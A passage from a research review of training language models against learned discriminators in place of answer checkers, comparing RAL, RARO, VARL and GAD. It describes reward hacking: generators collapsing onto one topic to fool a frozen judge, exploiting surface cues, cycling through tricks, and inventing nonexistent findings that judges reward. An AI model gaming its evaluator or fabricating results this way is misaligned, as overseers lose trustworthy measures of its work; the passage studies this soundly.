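In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use the discriminator's rating D as the only reward, except that badly formatted answers get zero. They call the method reinforced adversarial learning (RAL). In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model had to write a plausible research abstract. The 5,000 reference abstracts were all biomedical, but the generator's prompt didn't mention this.

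The frozen discriminator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given a generated abstract and a random real one and had to pick the real one. Its prompt described the real abstracts as medical and biomedical. The generator received a reward of 1 when the discriminator chose wrongly and 0 otherwise. The reward rose steadily, but by step 2,000, 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, a topic outside the target field, though their wording varied.

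With a co-trained discriminator based on Qwen3-14B, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical. Their diversity fell at first and then returned to about its starting level. Like Haiku, this discriminator rated one abstract at a time, but it had learned from many, so it could pick up when the generator repeated a theme. Haiku had no way to learn this. If oysters feature in 98% of generated abstracts and 0.1% of real ones, the optimal rating for an oyster abstract is about 0.001, however well written it is.

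The collapse is strong evidence against relying on that particular judge, but the comparison changes several things at once. The judges were different models, Haiku compared pairs while the discriminator rated single abstracts, and Haiku's reward was binary while the discriminator's was continuous. Haiku was also never trained on the reference abstracts. Mao and colleagues' comparison of a co-trained image discriminator with a fixed similarity score has a related weakness. A better control would train the Qwen discriminator on the initial generator's abstracts and then freeze it, as in the GAD experiment.

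### Matching a checker without using it

Reward hacking is easiest to measure when answers are right or wrong. Bou and colleagues therefore tested RAL on three tasks with exact answers and used an answer checker only for evaluation. The table gives accuracy for multiplication and molecular formulas, and average reward for Countdown-Code. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Task | Generator | RAL, discriminator of equal size | RAL, larger discriminator | RLVR | Supervised training |
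|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication | 0.6B | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Molecular formulas | 8B | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

On multiplication and Countdown-Code, the confidence intervals for RLVR and for RAL with the larger discriminator overlap, so the two methods did about equally well. RAL also trained for longer than the baselines, and the figures are each method's best result on the held-out set during training. On molecular formulas, RAL clearly beat RLVR, but supervised training did best. Bou and colleagues suggest that RAL's graded ratings help when every answer in a group is wrong, because the discriminator can rate nearly right answers higher, whereas RLVR gives them all zero and learns nothing.

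"From reference samples alone" needs some qualification, because the discriminator's prompt also specifies what counts as correct. In the multiplication task, the prompt describes the real answers as exact products, and in Countdown-Code it lists the rules of a valid solution. The discriminator still gets no labels showing which generated answers are correct. Bou and colleagues also used a checker to remove incorrect reference solutions from the Countdown-Code data.

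An earlier method did less well against RLVR. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model to be both the generator and the discriminator. In its second role, the model reads an expert's answer and a generated one, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 for a correct choice and about half as much for a tie. The generator earns 1 when the discriminator picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. The ties keep the reward from becoming random noise once the two answers are equally good. The method, called RARO, achieved the following accuracies, in per cent:

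| Task and model size | Supervised training | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

The gap to RLVR is 3.3 points on Countdown and 6.7 to 9.6 points on DeepMath, a set of general mathematics problems. A Countdown answer is much easier to check than to find, whereas checking a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. The learned reward thus came closer to matching RLVR on Countdown, where answers are easier for the discriminator to judge.

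The RAL and RARO results show that a co-trained discriminator can sometimes replace a checker. Neither tried a frozen version of its own discriminator on these tasks, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from updating the discriminator.

### Whether the discriminator learns surface cues

A natural objection to all these methods is that the discriminator is not trained to measure quality. It can separate real answers from generated ones by length, formatting or characteristic words, and the generator will then learn to imitate only those features.

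Bou and colleagues reply that such cues eventually stop being useful. Once generated answers have the same lengths as real ones, the discriminator can no longer use length to tell them apart and must rely on another difference. If the discriminator is capable enough, training becomes a curriculum that moves from superficial features to deeper ones. This fits the formula for the optimal discriminator, which depends only on features whose frequency differs between real and generated answers.

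The reply depends on the generator settling at the right value of each cue before moving on, which may not happen. When VARL's discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short while the judge's reward stayed low. Damani and colleagues solved this by having another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary. Bou and colleagues also remove some cues by hand. In Countdown-Code, for example, their discriminator receives only the arithmetic expression and whether the test file has changed.

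The exact-answer tasks are a weak test of the objection because a product of two numbers has almost no style, so the discriminator has little to learn except whether the answer is correct. These tasks do show that the discriminator can learn something about correctness. On multiplication, its accuracy fell towards 50% as the generator improved, but it still tended to give higher ratings to answers with smaller errors.

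Damani and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment gave a less favourable result. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to repair short programs, with human repairs as demonstrations. With the discriminator as the only reward, the model learned to make small edits like a human's, but its repairs weren't correct more often. Edit size is visible in every demonstration, but judging correctness requires understanding the program. Adding the checker raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed small.

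The hardest test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter generator against a 235-billion-parameter discriminator, then asked evaluators to pick the generated abstract from a pair. Biomedical experts picked the wrong one 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% for leading commercial models. Five language-model judges had an average error rate of 35% for RAL and at most 4% for every other system. Based on a sample of outputs, Bou and colleagues report that abstracts from later in training had more coherent arguments, with experiments designed to test the stated hypotheses.

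This suggests that the discriminator was detecting more than formatting and word choice. But the evaluators had to say which abstract was real, so the test measured resemblance to real abstracts rather than scientific merit. The generated abstracts also describe preliminary findings that don't exist, since the generator received only the title. Real abstracts report such findings, so the discriminator would likely reward the generator for inventing them.

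### Cycles instead of collapse

The generator can still fool a co-trained discriminator, but usually for a shorter time than a frozen one. In RAL's abstract-writing experiments, the reward followed a sawtooth pattern, rising when the generator found a feature that fooled the discriminator and falling when the discriminator learned to recognise it. Bou and colleagues see this pattern as evidence for a curriculum, but it could also appear if the generator returned to earlier features after the discriminator had forgotten them. In the grant experiment, they therefore added old samples to the discriminator's training data. Its accuracy on these samples stayed high while its accuracy on new ones rose and fell, which makes simple forgetting less likely.

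When Cai and colleagues removed the old samples from RARO, the generator learned to cycle through ways of fooling the discriminator. The discriminator's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps. Eventually the discriminator output a tie every time, and learning stopped. Accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, about the same as with supervised training alone.

Even with stored samples, some instability remained. In RARO's poetry-writing experiment, the training rewards and the score on held-out prompts both oscillated, though the held-out score trended upward overall. RAL's success at fooling the evaluators also fluctuated between checkpoints. Damani and colleagues say their engineering effort reduced VARL's instability but didn't eliminate it.

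These swings are a problem in the tasks where a learned reward is most useful, because the last checkpoint may come from a bad phase. A changing reward doesn't measure progress, so finding a better checkpoint requires human evaluators or a separate model.

### How capable the discriminator has to be

An older argument in AI alignment research holds that an evaluator must know more about whether an action is good than the agent it evaluates. The agent's best strategy is then to do what is actually good, because it can't predict the evaluator's mistakes. If the agent knows more, it can look for actions that only seem good.

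General intelligence may not be enough to give the evaluator this advantage. For example, an evaluator may have to check every picture that exists to rule out plagiarism, while an artist can plagiarise after seeing just one. One proposed remedy is to show the evaluator how the agent arrived at its action. This is hard to do in adversarial training, because seeing the generator's internal process would reveal which answers are generated. RAL and VARL hide the generator's reasoning from the discriminator.

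RAL's results with different discriminator sizes partly support the argument. Larger discriminators learned better rewards on all three exact-answer tasks. On Countdown-Code, small discriminators stopped helping or made the generator worse, and a 14-billion-parameter one came close to RLVR. Only the 32-billion-parameter discriminator, about 19 times the generator's size, outperformed RLVR. Cai and colleagues also expect that a reward model needs to be at least as capable as the generator.

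A discriminator can be useful even when it is no larger than the generator. On multiplication, a discriminator the same size as the generator still brought accuracy to 86%, and on molecular formulas an equal-sized one beat RLVR. RAL's discriminators also answer with a single token, while its generators can reason for thousands of tokens before answering. The discriminator's ratings can contain many errors and still provide a useful reward, as long as better answers get higher ratings on average and the generator doesn't find the exceptions. Co-training helps with the second condition because it keeps giving the discriminator labelled examples of the generator's current outputs, which the evaluator in the original argument doesn't get.

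GAD even found that larger discriminators did worse. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and the corresponding change lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 50.5. GAD concludes that the student and discriminator should be evenly matched. However, GAD updates its discriminator at every step, whereas RAL skips updates when the discriminator is already too accurate. A large discriminator may therefore help only if something keeps it from becoming too accurate. The tasks also differ, and judging exact answers probably requires more ability than recognising a teacher's style. No experiment varied discriminator size and update rule together, so the cause remains uncertain.

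Discriminator size could become a harder constraint as generators grow. In RAL's exact-answer tasks, the best results came from discriminators at least four times as large as the generator, which isn't possible when the generator is already the largest model available. More reasoning by the discriminator might partly make up for its smaller size. When Cai and colleagues stopped RARO's discriminator from reasoning before it gave its output, it chose a tie every time, and accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%.
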